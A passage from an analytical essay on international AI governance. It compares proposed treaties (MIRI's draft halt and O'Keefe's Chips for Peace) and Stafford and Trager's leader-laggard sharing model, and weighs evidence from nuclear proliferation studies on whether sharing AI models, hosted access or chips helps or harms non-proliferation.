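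Limits on training would weaken if researchers kept finding better methods. MIRI's researchers therefore argue that "the narrow set of research aimed at this goal must be stopped", meaning research towards superintelligence. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched within the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress.

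The research ban thus determines whether the limit on training delays a follower by about four years or much longer. The ban is also hard to enforce. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and it assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The draft mainly offers members the right to buy, own and run AI chips under supervision, which MIRI's researchers call "a positive incentive to join the agreement". Part of the benefit is that other states would not interfere with the chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries or use members' models through APIs, though the draft allows for bans on both. A state that only wants to use existing AI might therefore gain little by joining unless members adopted those bans.

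Giving a member the weights of a closed frontier model would be far more dangerous under this treaty than it is today. Other developers now match most such models within months. Under the treaty, no one could legally train an equivalent model, so almost all of the recipient's use of the model would count as added risk. The draft treaty does not require members to share such weights.

Chips create a different risk, because a member could accumulate them and then leave. Ten thousand H200s, each running at the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, could carry out 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about ten months. Those are the times other states would have to respond after the member expelled the inspectors.

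To guard against this, the draft would let its governing council limit how many chips the world makes each year and let inspectors require mechanisms for switching chips off remotely. Every council member, including the United States and China, would have to consent to any sale of chipmaking machines. These precautions matter more under a successful halt than they would today, because a member that broke away would no longer be one of many developers near the frontier.

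### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, is looser. Members would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. O'Keefe thinks models that don't contribute meaningfully to large-scale risks "should be outside the jurisdiction of Chips for Peace", so each state would decide for itself whether to allow their open release. Sharing these models would do almost no harm, but it would be a weak inducement wherever developers publish similar ones.

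For a dangerous model, members would agree on rules for "whether and how the model may be deployed", which could ban publishing it. Export controls might also expand to cover "the weights of models known to present a large risk", and developers would have to protect their weights against theft. The plan would leave most research unrestricted, so members would still learn from one another's published methods.

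He wants members to share benefits "especially with states that would not benefit by default". Free models alone do little for such states, as the rural clinic example showed. He also wants these states to help design the terms. But benefits must be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", which is difficult. Hosted access and cash are fairly robust to defection, but weights aren't robust to it at all.

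The effect of Chips for Peace on the lag depends mainly on China. O'Keefe expects the United States and its democratic allies to form the core, and leaves open whether other states may join. In late 2026, the best Chinese open model was 64 days behind the frontier when it came out, and the best American one was 175 days behind. If only American developers stopped publishing weights, recipients would wait as long as before for the best free model. If only Chinese developers stopped, the wait might rise to about 175 days, assuming American open developers could keep up without Chinese models to learn from.

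Without China, premise 4 is nearly true of software under Chips for Peace, at least at first. This could change over time if the allies shut China out of the chip supply chain. Chinese developers might then fall further behind, which would make shared models both more attractive and more dangerous. O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry, which would weaken this leverage.

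### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

So far, we have assumed that the recipient only uses what it receives. But sharing might also lead it to give up its own AI programme, or help it to build one.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) studies when a leader can share some of its technology to persuade a laggard to stop competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

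In the model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Every discovery is useful, but one will be a breakthrough that benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other. Nobody knows in advance which discovery that will be.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first and keeps it to itself. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends for good and they race.

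Whether the leader and the laggard both accept a sharing agreement depends on the gap between them. A laggard very close to the leader would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader very far ahead may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself, because the laggard is no threat. Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for the case where both accept only if the gap is moderate.

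In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The bargain works if the laggard is two discoveries behind, which is about five periods of research on average. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard races, and if it is three or more, the leader refuses to share. If the penalty for losing is lowered from 4 units a period to 1, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

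In other cases, a large gap is enough. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind will give up even without a deal. If accidents are harmful, the leader may keep sharing with such a laggard just to stop it from experimenting.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is less reliable than sharing technology with it. As the leader moves ahead, the laggard becomes less of a threat, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or leave early. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard keeps up and could return to the race at any time. As argued earlier, cash adds little to proliferation, but because it doesn't help the laggard keep up, it may not sustain a long agreement.

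Hosted access probably has the same weakness as cash, since a state that has only used a model through an API has learned less about building one. Stafford and Trager mention this kind of access in a footnote but don't model it separately.

The bargain can hold even when one side could cheat in secret. In one version, the laggard can research in secret but sometimes prefers not to, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. That deal may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is withholding a discovery.

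The model doesn't include unaided spread, so the laggard learns only from its own research and from the leader. If each shared discovery would have become public seven periods later anyway, then at the example's discount rate of about 5% a period, receiving it early is worth only 30% as much to the laggard as receiving something it would never otherwise get. The laggard then has less reason to give up its own research. Open release therefore weakens the bargain, which works best when the leader controls what it offers.

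In this model, sharing replaces the laggard's own research but also makes the laggard better able to restart that research. That ability enforces the deal, and it is also what critics of sharing fear. Stafford and Trager don't try to measure a unit of AI knowledge, so their model can't show whether China's present lag is too small, too large or about right for a bargain.

### Did nuclear aid spread the bomb?

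Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it, and won a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is not the only reason, since alliances with nuclear powers also discouraged countries from building their own weapons.

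Historians disagree about whether states gave up nuclear weapons in return for aid. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping the states that gave up weapons and also aided some states outside the treaty. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of aid persuaded some states to join. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium it had made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, most of the main suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements.

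In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical. He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and compared countries year by year, adjusting for factors such as wealth and security threats. Countries that had received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to get the bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train scientists and make a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed. But he also found, as Stafford and Trager note, that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. An agreement that combines aid with a pledge of restraint could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which effect is stronger.

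In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied the most dangerous kind of nuclear help, which he called sensitive assistance. It covers government help with designing or building a bomb, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. France's help to Israel and China's help to Pakistan are the clearest examples. But West Germany helped Brazil with enrichment, and Brazil never built a bomb. Kroenig doubted that ordinary civilian cooperation had the same effect.

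In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical aid, the nearest equivalent to a sharing clause run by an international body. Using records of its projects since 1972, they found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and handling of reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries learn much less about making a bomb from the IAEA's projects in medicine and farming.

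These studies show that aid and weapons programmes were correlated, but the correlation can be misleading because a government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to ask for aid. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 states want the bomb and half of those start a weapons programme, whether or not they get aid. If 80% of the states that want the bomb obtain aid, and 40% of the rest do, then 8 of the 48 aided states start a programme and only 2 of the 52 others do. Aided states are more than four times as likely to start one, even though aid had no effect.

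Fuhrmann and his critics debated the causes of proliferation in the journal *International Security* in 2010. Adjusting for threats and wealth makes those causes easier to identify, but some doubt remains because researchers can't observe what leaders privately want. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which gave them up, so a few changes in how researchers classify aid could alter the results for acquisition.

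In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. He argues that these programmes make it easier to build a weapon but also draw foreign attention and make sanctions more costly. A country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose if its suppliers catch it cheating.

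Even a government that wants the bomb may not benefit from help. Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that nuclear assistance has often failed to speed up weapons programmes and has sometimes slowed them. Recipients may lack the practical skills that come from solving problems themselves, or have leaders who manage scientists badly. Libya bought enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but was still far from a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003.

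The studies agree most that the type of help suppliers provided matters. Help with enriching uranium or separating plutonium is more worrying than a research reactor, which is more worrying than a hospital's radiation equipment. For AI, help with training frontier models is closest to enrichment technology, while hosted access to a medical model is closer to the radiation equipment. The evidence on whether aid makes governments want weapons is much weaker.

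### Where uranium differs from software

The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. A simple uranium bomb needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and can be weighed by inspectors. A reactor eventually stops if its supplier stops sending fuel. Chips are also scarce, countable and hard to make, and they wear out or become obsolete within years. But when a recipient copies a model's weights, the original is still there for inspectors to find, and the weights work just as well after the supplier stops helping.

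The nuclear and AI baselines also differ. Without help from a state such as France or China, a country might have needed ten years or more to build an enrichment plant, so aid could make a large difference. A state that receives an AI model may get only a few months' head start before a comparable model is published for free. The nuclear results therefore probably exaggerate the effect of sharing a model that followers will soon match. They are more relevant to chips, unpublished training methods, and any model whose open equivalent an agreement has delayed for years.

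Montgomery's point about failed aid applies less to software. Engineers who receive centrifuges must learn to assemble and run them, and may never succeed. An AI model runs equally well for any owner with the right hardware, and it can help its users correct their mistakes. Training a new frontier model still requires practical experience, so a country might use a shared model easily but be unable to build its successor.

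Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Reactor fuel is usually not enriched enough for a bomb, so a supplier can provide electricity without providing a weapon. An AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws for an attacker. O'Keefe himself calls the analogy between chips and highly enriched uranium imperfect, because chips have far more harmless uses. A strict limit on chips would therefore deprive recipients of more than a limit on enriched uranium does.

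Whether shared AI replaces a recipient's own programme may depend on how reliable the supply is. If a country can count on cheap hosted access for ten years, it has less reason to spend billions training its own model. After the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a government might reasonably conclude that it needs its own model. The power to withdraw access protects the provider against misuse, but withdrawing it without clear rules gives recipients a reason to build the programmes the agreement was meant to replace.
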